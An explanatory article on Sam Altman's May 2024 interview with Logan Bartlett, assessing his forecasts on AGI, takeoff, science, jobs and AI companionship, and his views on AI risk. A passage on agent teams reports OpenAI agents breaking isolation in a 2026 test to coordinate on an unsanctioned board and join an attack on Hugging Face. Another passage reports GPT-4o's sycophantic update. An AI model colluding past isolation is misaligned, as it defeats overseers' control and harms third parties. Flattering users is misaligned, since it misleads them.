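# Sam Altman's Interview with Logan Bartlett of Redpoint Ventures (May 2024)

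## What is this interview, and when was it made?

On 13 May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an interview to Logan Bartlett, an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4o, that day. The two begin with the launch, then discuss jobs, artificial general intelligence, safety, regulation and Altman's life since ChatGPT made him famous. Bartlett released the recording the next day as episode 104 of his podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, under the title *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024). It runs for 46 minutes and 30 seconds.

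The interview is from May 2024, though people sometimes date it to 2023. The difference matters because Altman was speaking after a year in which OpenAI had grown very fast and its board had fired and reinstated him.

### Altman and OpenAI in May 2024

Altman was president of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies, from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography that accompanies Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and took charge of it in 2019. He has also personally invested in startups, including Airbnb, Stripe and Reddit. 20VC's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on the Future of Foundation Models* (2024), a podcast episode from the month before the Bartlett interview, put OpenAI's valuation at $90 billion and revenue at more than $2 billion.

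Most of that growth came after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. By the middle of 2023, Altman himself was drawing crowds. In *The unstoppable craze of Sam Altman and OpenAI*, the technology reporter Kylie Robison (2023) recounts getting up at dawn to secure a good seat for one of his panels in San Francisco. A few months earlier, at the South by Southwest festival, his audience had filled the room and the overflow area.

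In mid-November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he can't go out to eat in public anymore* (2024) repeats the board's stated reason, that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned in less than a week, and the board's membership then changed. Two days before the dismissal, the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton had interviewed him for their podcast Hard Fork. The New York Times reissued that conversation after the crisis as *An Interview With Sam Altman*, to help explain how he had become a figure of controversy inside his own company. The crisis was six months old when Altman met Bartlett, and it was one of the subjects they discussed. In May 2024, the month of their interview, OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the existential dangers of AI, as Quartz later reported.

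### Bartlett, Redpoint and the show

Redpoint is a Silicon Valley firm that managed about $6 billion at the time. It had invested in Snowflake, Twilio, DraftKings and Netflix. Redpoint's *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, the page for the firm's AI podcast, also lists Stripe and the French AI developer Mistral as investments. Bartlett invests in software companies for Redpoint. The firm counts his show among its own podcasts and hosts the Altman interview on its website under the title *Sam Altman talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI*.

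Bartlett is a venture investor, not a reporter, and his show does not present itself as journalism. Its stated purpose is to draw out tactics and lessons from people who run important startups, for listeners who want to become better chief executives, investors or board members. He asks Altman some questions that a technology investor would be expected to ask, including how OpenAI makes money and what happens to startups that build products on its models. Redpoint has a commercial interest in the answers. A venture investor also has reason to stay on good terms with the head of the most prominent company in the field, although nothing in the published material shows that this changed what Bartlett asked.

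The RoboNuggets newsletter article *I watched Sam Altman's first interview post GPT4o launch* praises Bartlett's questions as insightful. Allie K. Miller, who teaches business leaders about AI, went through the video topic by topic in *Here's what Sam Altman thinks about AGI and having AI girlfriends* (AI with Allie, 2024) and found it one of the most fascinating Altman interviews she had seen. She was startled to hear Altman say that nobody before Bartlett had asked him which new jobs AI would create.

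Bartlett had also heard the arguments about AI risk before. Most of his guests in 2023 were founders, chief executives and investors, but a handful talked to him about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, talked to him for 3 hours and 18 minutes. The interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, lasted an hour and 49 minutes and included chapters on whether to pause AI progress and on the probability of a catastrophe. Altman's interview was less than half as long as Amodei's but had 19 chapters to Amodei's 24. That pace makes short answers to hard questions likely, so a brief reply from Altman is weak evidence that he had nothing more to say.

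Altman also appeared in similar settings that spring. The 20VC interview came out on 15 April, and the Stanford talk, in which he gave advice to aspiring AI entrepreneurs, came out on 1 May.

The show's name has caused some confusion because it was originally Cartoon Avatars. A surviving directory entry under that name explains that Bartlett was perhaps better known for what he and his cartoon avatar posted on Twitter than for his work at Redpoint. It advertised the show as offering the memes, feuds and gossip that technology people share in their group chats. In December 2022 the show looked back on its "first year of Cartoon Avatars", and the episode of 13 January 2023, with the journalist Kara Swisher, still used the Cartoon Avatars accounts. In the episode listing of The Logan Bartlett Show, the first chapter of the episode from eight days later is "Introducing the Logan Bartlett Show".

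The Altman interview therefore appeared under the show's new name, sixteen months after the change. Until late August 2023, the show's notes linked to an Apple Podcasts address containing the words "three cartoon avatars", and the podcast directory Podknife still lists the Altman episode under the old name, Cartoon Avatars. That listing has the same title and date and is for the same recording.

### Why the date is 2024

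The interview's content dates it to 2024, since Altman discusses GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, and his dismissal in November 2023. According to the show's notes, it was recorded on the day of the GPT-4o announcement. Business Insider, writing on Friday 17 May, referred to an episode "published Tuesday", which was 14 May. The Digital Revolution with Jim Kunkle's *Sam Altman Interview w/Commentary* (2024), a podcast that played five clips from the conversation that week, also places it after OpenAI's Spring Update, where the company presented GPT-4o.

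Altman doesn't seem to have been a guest on the show in 2023 either. The numbered episodes that year run from 46, on 6 January, to 89, on 15 December, and he is not the guest in 46 to 63 or in 65 to 89. He is also absent from the producers' year-end compilation of fifteen stories from their best interviews, which included Amodei's and Yudkowsky's. They would hardly have left out the most famous executive in AI if they had interviewed him.

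His name does turn up in the 2023 listings, however, which may be how the wrong date arose:

- On 10 February Bartlett interviewed Matt Mochary, who coaches chief executives, and the episode's title introduces him as the coach behind Sam Altman.
- On 11 August Wade Foster, who runs the software company Zapier, had a chapter on his relationship with Altman.
- On 22 September the guest was Altman's brother Jack, the founder of the software company Lattice, and the title promises stories of growing up with Sam.

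The most likely source of the confusion is The Logan Bartlett Show's episode of 6 May 2023, *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, which has a chapter titled "Sam Altman Interview". Yudkowsky is the guest throughout, and the chapter title does not identify which Altman interview he and Bartlett were discussing. It cannot have been this one, which took place a year later.

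On 20 May, Redpoint reissued the 2024 recording under the same title as a bonus episode of Unsupervised Learning, its AI podcast. Every chapter up to the end of the conversation starts exactly nine seconds earlier than in the original, so the only visible change to the interview is a shorter introduction. The time mark for a quotation therefore depends on the version. According to the reissue's chapter list, Redpoint partners Jacob Effron (a former product manager at the health company Flatiron Health) and Patrick Chase (a former machine-learning engineer at LinkedIn) begin a debrief at 45:21. It takes up between eight and nine minutes of the 54-minute episode.

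### The course of the conversation

The show published a list of nineteen chapters with the episode. Some are only about fifteen seconds long, which suggests that the divisions are rough. The producers wrote the chapter titles, so wording such as "Debunking AGI" is not necessarily Altman's. The list below gives the chapters in order, with the shortest merged into their neighbours.

| Starts at | Subject | Length |
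|---|---|---|
| 0:50 | The personal effect of leading OpenAI | 0:54 |
| 1:44 | GPT-4o, its uses and how OpenAI made it | 6:52 |
| 8:36 | AI in communication and creative work | 1:45 |
| 10:21 | Making money, open source, future directions | 6:21 |
| 16:42 | Jobs | 3:47 |
| 20:29 | Artificial general intelligence and scientific progress | 3:49 |
| 24:18 | Interpretability, regulation and safety | 4:37 |
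| 28:55 | Effects on society and fast takeoff | 2:04 |
| 30:59 | Personal and professional challenges | 9:22 |
| 40:21 | Creativity and personal identity | 2:48 |
| 43:09 | Schools | 1:21 |
| 44:30 | Life with advanced AI | 2:00 |

The press took most interest in a remark about fame, a subject that takes up less than a minute at the start of the interview. Altman told Bartlett that he had expected AI and OpenAI to become important but had not expected to lose the ability to go out to dinner in his own city. He called it "a strangely isolating way to live". Business Insider, Futurism and Business Today all built articles on this. The Business Today article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI fame* (Dixit, 2024), appears to merge two of Altman's sentences into one that he did not say, judging by the fuller version in the other two. The error is small, but it is a good reason to check his exact words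 against the recording.

Altman next discusses the launch of GPT-4o, a multimodal model, which handles text, speech and images in one system. He describes keeping his phone beside him while he works and asking it questions aloud without interrupting his work.

In the part on business, Bartlett asks about open-source models. The more exact term for AI is open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot take the model back after releasing it, so the question bears on safety as well as competition. Bartlett and Altman also touch on OpenAI's plans for a new corporate structure. One relevant form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

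At 20:29 the conversation turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI, or mean different things when they predict when it will arrive.

The next ten minutes or so contain most of the terms used in arguments about AI risk. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Developers train models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot find the reason for an answer just by reading the code. A catastrophic risk is a possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society. A regulatory threshold is a level of capability, computing power or company size above which a developer takes on special legal duties. Much of the dispute over AI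 law is about which of these to measure and where to set the threshold. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models to the public so that the company and society can learn from each one before a stronger one arrives. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in a short time, such as days or months, which would leave little time for that learning.

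Interpretability, regulation, safety and takeoff together take up 6 minutes and 41 seconds, about a seventh of the recording and only slightly more than the part on making money. The personal chapter that follows is by far the longest. Altman also talked to Bartlett about being fired the previous November, and recalled spending those days in an "adrenaline-charged state", with little food or sleep.

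## What did Altman predict, and how have the predictions fared?

Later events bear on four of Altman's forecasts: how AGI will arrive, whether AI will make scientific discoveries, how much one person will be able to do with it, and whether people will fall in love with it. Miller's newsletter, AI with Allie, has the fullest published account of these forecasts. She quotes Altman on productivity and romance but paraphrases him on AGI and science.

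### AGI as part of a curve

Altman told Bartlett that he sees AI progress as a continuous exponential curve, with AGI somewhere along it rather than arriving at a single moment. An exponential quantity doubles at regular intervals, so no point on the curve stands out from its neighbours. If AI progresses this way, nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrived.

He already held this view in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement he wrote for OpenAI, he described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and expected progress to continue from there. According to RoboNuggets, he also told Bartlett that GPT-5 might reach users as a stream of improvements rather than in one big launch. Instead, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a new family of models and immediately cut off access to the old ones. In a 2025 talk, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI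 on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he similarly said that the move from AI assistants to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would feel continuous.

Miller agrees that AGI is a spectrum, but objects that the continuous view spares Altman from having to define AGI. OpenAI's mission is to build AGI that benefits everyone, and she argues that a company with that mission should know what each of those words means and tell the world regularly.

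OpenAI had published definitions. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the 2023 plan describes it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. These definitions differ, because a system could do most paid work better than people and still be worse than them at much else. Neither comes with a test, so a narrower version of Miller's objection still holds. OpenAI has no way to tell whether a given model meets its definitions.

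Gradual progress doesn't excuse this. Children grow up gradually, but the law still sets an age of adulthood because rights and duties depend on it. OpenAI has also made promises that depend on AGI. The 2023 plan refers to a clause in the charter about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in "late-stage AGI development". Outsiders can't hold the company to that promise if nobody can say when the late stage has begun.

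In later statements, Altman played down the term AGI more than he defined it. At a New York Times event in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He expected the world to go on mostly as before, followed by a long continuation to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Alex Heath, who reported the remarks for The Verge, took them as an attempt to lower expectations. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* similarly reports that he expected AGI within five years, with "surprisingly little" effect on society. In August 2025, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

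Altman has a fair point about why people can't agree on what counts as AGI. He said at the Technical University of Munich that ten years earlier, many people would have taken systems like GPT-4 or GPT-5 for AGI, whereas now they see a nice little chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* connects this with the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. This effect explains why a definition of AGI is hard to keep, but it is also a reason to write one down in advance.

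The forecast has held up fairly well. By December 2026, AI had done things that many people would once have said only AGI could do, and there was still no agreed date for AGI's arrival. This is weak support, though, because without a test for AGI, people would probably disagree about the date even if there had been a sudden jump.

### What the curve implies about fast takeoff

Altman's view of AGI as a continuous curve doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. A continuous curve can still become very steep, so society may not always get time to adjust.

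METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, which is very fast but is steady growth rather than a leap within days.

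For a takeoff in days or a few months, the doublings would have to speed up, for instance because AI was doing more of the research that improves AI. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold rise, would take about 23 months instead of 36. The twentieth doubling would take about two weeks, and the curve would still have no break in it. METR's own figures show some sign of a speed-up, since its March 2025 estimate of the doubling time was longer, at about seven months. But a time horizon is only one measure of ability, and a doubling on software tasks may not mean an equal gain elsewhere.

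Altman knew that the transition to AGI could start smoothly and end abruptly. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 plan that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, the company expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly".

The plan sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman prefers that AGI come soon and the takeoff be slow. A slow takeoff gives people time to adapt and to work on safety by trial and error. He argues that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely because it leaves less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could put to use all at once after a breakthrough. This argument also favours a company that wants to build AGI soon. One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers,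 thought Altman was clearly biased on this point, though not necessarily wrong.

Other readers there disagreed about whether a fast takeoff was worth planning for at all. One complained that Altman was not taking seriously the possibility that an AGI could enter one for reasons no outsider could understand. The basic argument is that a system that became expert at reprogramming itself could make large gains in little time. Another reader had studied that argument and found it grossly implausible. A third put the chance at 1 to 5 per cent, arguing that ordinary computers face physical limits that the brain is already near. The disagreement is mostly about what would limit such a system. If better software is enough, the gains could come quickly, but if progress also requires new chips, experiments and factories, it has to wait for them.

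Miller's account leaves out what Altman told Bartlett about fast takeoff. The Logan Bartlett Show's chapter list places the subject at 29:11, in a chapter lasting under two minutes. Altman's view is clearer from his earlier remarks. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was "very afraid of the fast take-offs", a remark discussed in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*. Hetzner (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost* that Altman argued for a gradual rollout of AI in a Stanford talk released on 1 May 2024, shortly before he met Bartlett.

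Altman then came to expect faster progress. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman* reports that in February 2026, at an event in India called Express Adda, he said that the takeoff was faster than he had originally expected, that AGI was close and that the world was not prepared. He still might not call this a fast takeoff in the sense of days or months, but he has revised his view in the direction he had called frightening three years earlier.

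### Scientific discovery

By Miller's account, Altman also told Bartlett that AI that makes new scientific discoveries was not close, but that he wouldn't rule it out. AI with Allie doesn't give a reason for his caution. He had already treated the subject as a special case in the 2023 plan, which suggests that AI able to accelerate science might have more impact than everything else.

Altman was more confident by 2025. That August he discussed GPT-5 and hard scientific questions with the interviewer Cleo Abram (transcribed by The Singju Post as *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next*, 2025). In October the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what GPT-6 might do for research (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). In India in 2026, Altman said that AI systems could already do new research on their own.

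On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

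The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

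The dispute matters much more for who deserves the prize and how original OpenAI's agents were than for Altman's forecast. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and AI agents turned it into a proof that nobody had published. His own proof with Alpöge was also heavily AI-assisted. On either account, AI contributed to a major discovery less than 28 months after Altman said such things were not close.

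The "not close" part of the forecast looks too cautious, unless it meant only a couple of years. Adding "but possible" keeps the forecast from being wrong but also weakens it, because the two parts together fit almost any outcome.

METR's November report suggests that Navier–Stokes was not a one-off. Public models' time horizon, the task length at which they fail half the time, was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But 27 hours is only a few days of a researcher's work, and a research programme can take years. The Navier–Stokes agents got past that limit partly by working in great numbers, and partly because a computer can check a proof step by step. A claim in biology usually needs an experiment, which takes time however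 many agents there are.

Miller found it strange that Altman's main measure of AI "changing the world" was growth in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. She would have preferred measures such as health, happiness or the rate of scientific discovery. The Navier–Stokes proof is a triumph by her standards, but it adds little to GDP, at least until somebody finds a use for it.

### One person doing the work of thousands

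When Bartlett asked what the future would look like, Altman imagined one person matching the output of "hundreds or thousands of well-coordinated people", but he gave no date. Miller had seen AI improve performance on particular tasks by between 20 per cent and a factor of 16. Altman imagined an improvement by a factor of hundreds or more across a person's whole output.

She doubted that a person could get there by directing each agent directly. She guessed that OpenAI had a hub in mind, in which the person gives a job to one central AI system that splits it among hundreds or thousands of agents and collects the results. A hub would make it easier to keep the agents "well-coordinated". A thousand people who all need to keep in touch have 499,500 pairs to maintain, which is one reason large organisations spend so much time in meetings. A hub with a thousand agents needs a thousand links, and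 the person only has to talk to the hub.

Altman wrote in a post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, according to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki. By October 2025, he and Cowen were discussing when AI would run most of a company division.

The Navier–Stokes result is the most striking evidence that large teams of agents can work. For one kind of problem, a team on the scale that Altman described did something that generations of mathematicians had not. Ten thousand agents ran for 88 hours, which makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. That isn't equivalent to 440 years of human work, because many agents may have repeated each other or followed dead ends, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. The result also wasn't one person's achievement,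 since OpenAI's staff built the models and the company supplied the computers.

Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 during which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The future Altman described requires agents that coordinate well and also do what the person wants.

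The other obstacle is checking the agents' work. If someone hands out a thousand tasks, each at the limit of METR's time horizon, about 500 will fail, and the person has to find out which. At five minutes per task, that takes 83 hours, about two weeks of full-time work. Software can do the checking for some tasks, such as formal proofs, which takes almost none of the person's time. But when a person must judge whether a contract is sound or a design is any good, the time spent checking limits how many agents one person can use. So by December 2026 Altman's forecast had come close to true in some work with checkable answers, but it had not yet come true for a typical office worker.

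### New jobs

Bartlett asked which new jobs AI would create. Altman guessed they would be in art or creative work, and in "human, in person, fantastic experiences". His reasoning seems to be that people will still pay for other people's company when machines can do most other things. Miller joked that this was good news for event planners. She suggested jobs looking after the technology, including AI avatar manager and AI operations.

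Altman still held this view a year later, when he told the comedian Theo Von that people will value deeply human experiences most, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. Lichtenberg (2025), covering the same conversation for Fortune, pointed out that such a future is deeply unsettling for people who lose their livelihoods in the near term.

This forecast is the hardest to score because Altman named a kind of work but gave no number of jobs, wage or date. Live events and handmade art could become more valued while employing far fewer people than AI displaces. Altman described what will stay scarce, which doesn't answer Bartlett's underlying question of whether there will be enough work.

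### The "ChatGPT girlfriend"

Nearly 40 minutes into the interview, Altman brought up headlines and internet comments predicting that everyone would fall in love with ChatGPT and have a "ChatGPT girlfriend". "I bet not," he said. "I think we're so wired to care long-term about other humans."

Altman was denying that everyone would have an AI partner, not that many people would. Miller also doubted that everyone would, but she had already met someone who did. A technician at one of her talks told her that he had been lonely and had created an AI boyfriend, whom he named, flirted with and talked to about his day. He asked her whether people and AIs would one day marry. She counts loneliness and nihilism among the biggest emotional problems of the time, and thinks AI might ease one while making the other worse.

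Surveys suggest he was not a rare case. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, found that 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner, though trying one is far from having a relationship with it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, found that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. Those figures exclude dedicated companion apps, where most romantic conversations probably take place, and they don't measure how much the conversations mean to users.

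GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on the day of the interview, became the best-known test of Altman's bet. OpenAI updated the model in April 2025 but withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when it shouldn't have. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give high ratings to replies that please them, so training on those ratings can teach a model to flatter.

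This exposes a gap in Altman's reasoning. He expected people to be protected from falling for a chatbot because they are wired to care about other humans. People may well be wired that way, but the wiring responds to things like attention, warmth and a friendly voice, all of which a model can supply, so it may be part of why people fall for chatbots.

The launch of GPT-5 that August showed how attached some people had become. OpenAI immediately cut off GPT-4o, assuming almost everyone would welcome an upgrade. This set off the largest user backlash in its history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, and the company restored access to older models within days. Altman admitted to reporters over dinner that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". OpenAI had not considered that some users had parasocial relationships with the model, one-sided bonds like those fans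 form with celebrities. Altman insisted that such users were "a very small percentage". When asked, he said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o himself.

Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 900 million, so even one in a thousand would be more than 900,000 people. In that interview Altman talks about the responsibility of building something that some people rely on for support and companionship, and says that nothing OpenAI does has affected the world more than how it sets ChatGPT's personality. His own company's choices help decide the outcome of his predictions, which makes him an unusual forecaster. He seemed aware of this when he told Abram that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet, a remark that opens the transcript on Versolexis.

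OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, exactly 21 months after its launch. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, since by then only paying customers could use it, and they had to select it deliberately.

Altman has won the bet as he worded it. Most people don't have an AI partner, and there is no good evidence that people in general have stopped caring about each other. But in May 2024 he was answering the claim that everyone would fall in love with ChatGPT, which was never very likely. A great many people have tried AI romance, and a year after the interview OpenAI had to deal with some users' grief when it took away a model they loved.

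## What did Altman say about the dangers of advanced AI?

Altman told Bartlett he believed AI models would pose "significant catastrophic risks to the world", according to Allie Miller in AI with Allie. She quotes only that phrase and doesn't report which harms he had in mind, how likely he thought they were or how powerful a model would have to be to cause them. He was probably talking about future models, because he also said no open model at the time was inherently dangerous.

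He had been more specific a year earlier. He told Fox News that AI could design new pathogens and hack into computer systems, and he told ABC News that he was worried about large-scale disinformation (Fortune, 2023). He also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (printed in full in Meyer, 2023). Altman used a milder word, "catastrophic", with Bartlett, but he clearly wasn't saying that the danger had passed.

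### Interpretability and degrees of safety

The safety passages begin at 24:18 with a 53-second segment on interpretability, which The Logan Bartlett Show titles "The Importance of Interpretability in AI". Developers can test how a model behaves, but only in situations they think of. A model that behaves well for a bad reason may behave badly when the situation changes. If developers could see the reason, they could fix the fault before it did any harm.

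Two weeks later, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. He compared models with people, who can follow rules and explain their thinking even though nobody can read their brains neuron by neuron. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people have long experience of judging whether other people's explanations are honest and much less experience with models. A model's explanation is also more output, which may not match the process that produced the answer.

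At 27:26 Altman and Bartlett turn to safety in general. By Miller's account, Altman said that safety is not binary, which is how engineers and doctors usually think about it. An aircraft or a drug is never perfectly safe, so regulators ask how often it does harm, how bad the harm is and what people gain in return.

A developer still has to make a binary decision about whether to release a model, so somebody has to choose how much risk is too much. Altman was still making the argument from degrees in October 2026, when he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. That argument is reasonable for harms that people can repair or compensate, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe, after which nobody could adjust the balance. Altman had said something similar in a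 January 2023 interview, when he told the journalist Connie Loizos that ordinary safety engineering would carry over to most uses of AI, but that AGI needed new standards because "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine".

### The case for iterative deployment

Miller noticed that Altman kept coming back to iterative deployment, which he presented as a matter of public trust. His fullest explanation is in the Loizos interview, part of which a LessWrong user published as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He said the responsible course is to introduce AI "very gradually", so that the public, institutions and policymakers can learn what it does while the stakes are low. He did not want to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once".

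OpenAI later published its own version of the argument, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once pictured AGI as a sudden event, and with that in mind it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects AGI to come gradually, in which case a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

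The argument works if five things are true:

- Each model is only somewhat stronger than the one before.
- When a model goes wrong, the damage is small enough to repair.
- Somebody notices the damage and finds the cause.
- The fix still works on the next, stronger model.
- The developer waits for the fix before releasing that model.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a fair example of the method working.

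A fast takeoff would undermine the method by making the gap between one model and the next too large. But the method could also fail at an ordinary pace of progress. Developers can't learn whether a model's safeguards would stop it from designing a pathogen while it is too weak to design one, so the first failure they learn from might be serious.

Small risks also add up. If every release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe, fifty releases would carry a chance of about 1 in 20. Releasing models gradually therefore isn't enough if the risk of each release stays the same, though a single enormous release could easily be more dangerous than all fifty combined.

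Altman's own account of ChatGPT casts doubt on how much people learn from early releases. He told Loizos that the model behind it had been available to software developers for about ten months before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. He had expected people to see this step coming and was confused that it surprised them. In this case, society learned very little from gradual access until there was a product that anyone could use.

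Another weakness in the safety argument for iterative deployment is that it relies on the developer to be patient. Altman promised Loizos that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like", but one reader of the transcript doubted that competition would let him keep that promise. Miller thinks iterative deployment is also a "massive moat", because a company that ships often learns faster than its competitors. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to release models early even if doing so made nobody safer. Its enthusiasm for the safety argument is thus weak evidence for it, though the argument may still be right.

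The best reason to accept the argument anyway is that secrecy is also dangerous. A developer that keeps a strong model to itself learns less about how people would misuse it, and the public gets no time to prepare before a rival releases something similar.

### Open-weight models

Bartlett asked whether open-source models "present inherent danger in some ways". "No current one does, but I could imagine one that could," Altman replied.

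Miller was puzzled by the first half of this. She cited GPT-4chan, a model that generated hate speech, as an example of existing harm, though she acknowledged that Altman might be distinguishing a model from its misuse. That distinction isn't very reassuring for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control who uses it and users can train away its safeguards. Iterative deployment depends on being able to fix mistakes, so it applies least well to open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

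Altman had taken the same position in 2023 at the Technical University of Munich. The Decoder reported that he called open-source progress "really good" for now, but said people would have to think about it differently past some level of performance. He did not say in either answer what that level is or how to recognise it.

His reasons were not always about safety. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before the rival developer Stability did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", so at that time he saw openness partly as a way to hold back competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

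In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model. Altman then told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released two open-weight models that August.

By 2026 Altman was arguing for open models on grounds of liberty, a view TechRadar contrasts with Dario Amodei's. In a June essay Amodei had warned that Anthropic's Mythos model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could do great damage to finance and infrastructure in the wrong hands. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic also refused to endorse open-weight models. If Amodei is right about Mythos, an open-weight model of the same strength would pose the kind of danger that Altman could only imagine in 2024. The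 two men disagree about whether it is worse for anyone to be able to misuse a powerful tool or for a few companies to control the technology. Altman had already told Loizos that he wanted several AGIs in the world so that nobody became too powerful.

### The worst case and "lights out for all of us"

The most extreme wording in Miller's account of the Bartlett interview is the phrase about catastrophic risks. Altman's best-known description of a worst case comes from his January 2023 interview with Loizos, at an event run by her newsletter, StrictlyVC. When an audience member asked for his best and worst cases, Altman said that the best was so good he could hardly imagine it and that the bad case "is like lights out for all of us".

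People who quote this line often leave out what he said next, which was that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case", and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He said the importance of safety work was impossible to overstate, and he wanted to see much more of it. But he also said that making AI more capable and making it safe were "almost the same thing", and that deep learning, the method behind current models, was going to solve these problems.

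That last claim is the most doubtful. A more capable model may understand better what people want, but it can also do more damage if it pursues something else. A model needs to be safe enough for the abilities it has, and extra ability doesn't guarantee that. One reader of the transcript thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that worries about alignment (making AI's goals match people's) were overblown. Even so, Altman's confidence worried him more than that of pessimists such as Yudkowsky, because if Altman was wrong, humanity could lose control permanently.

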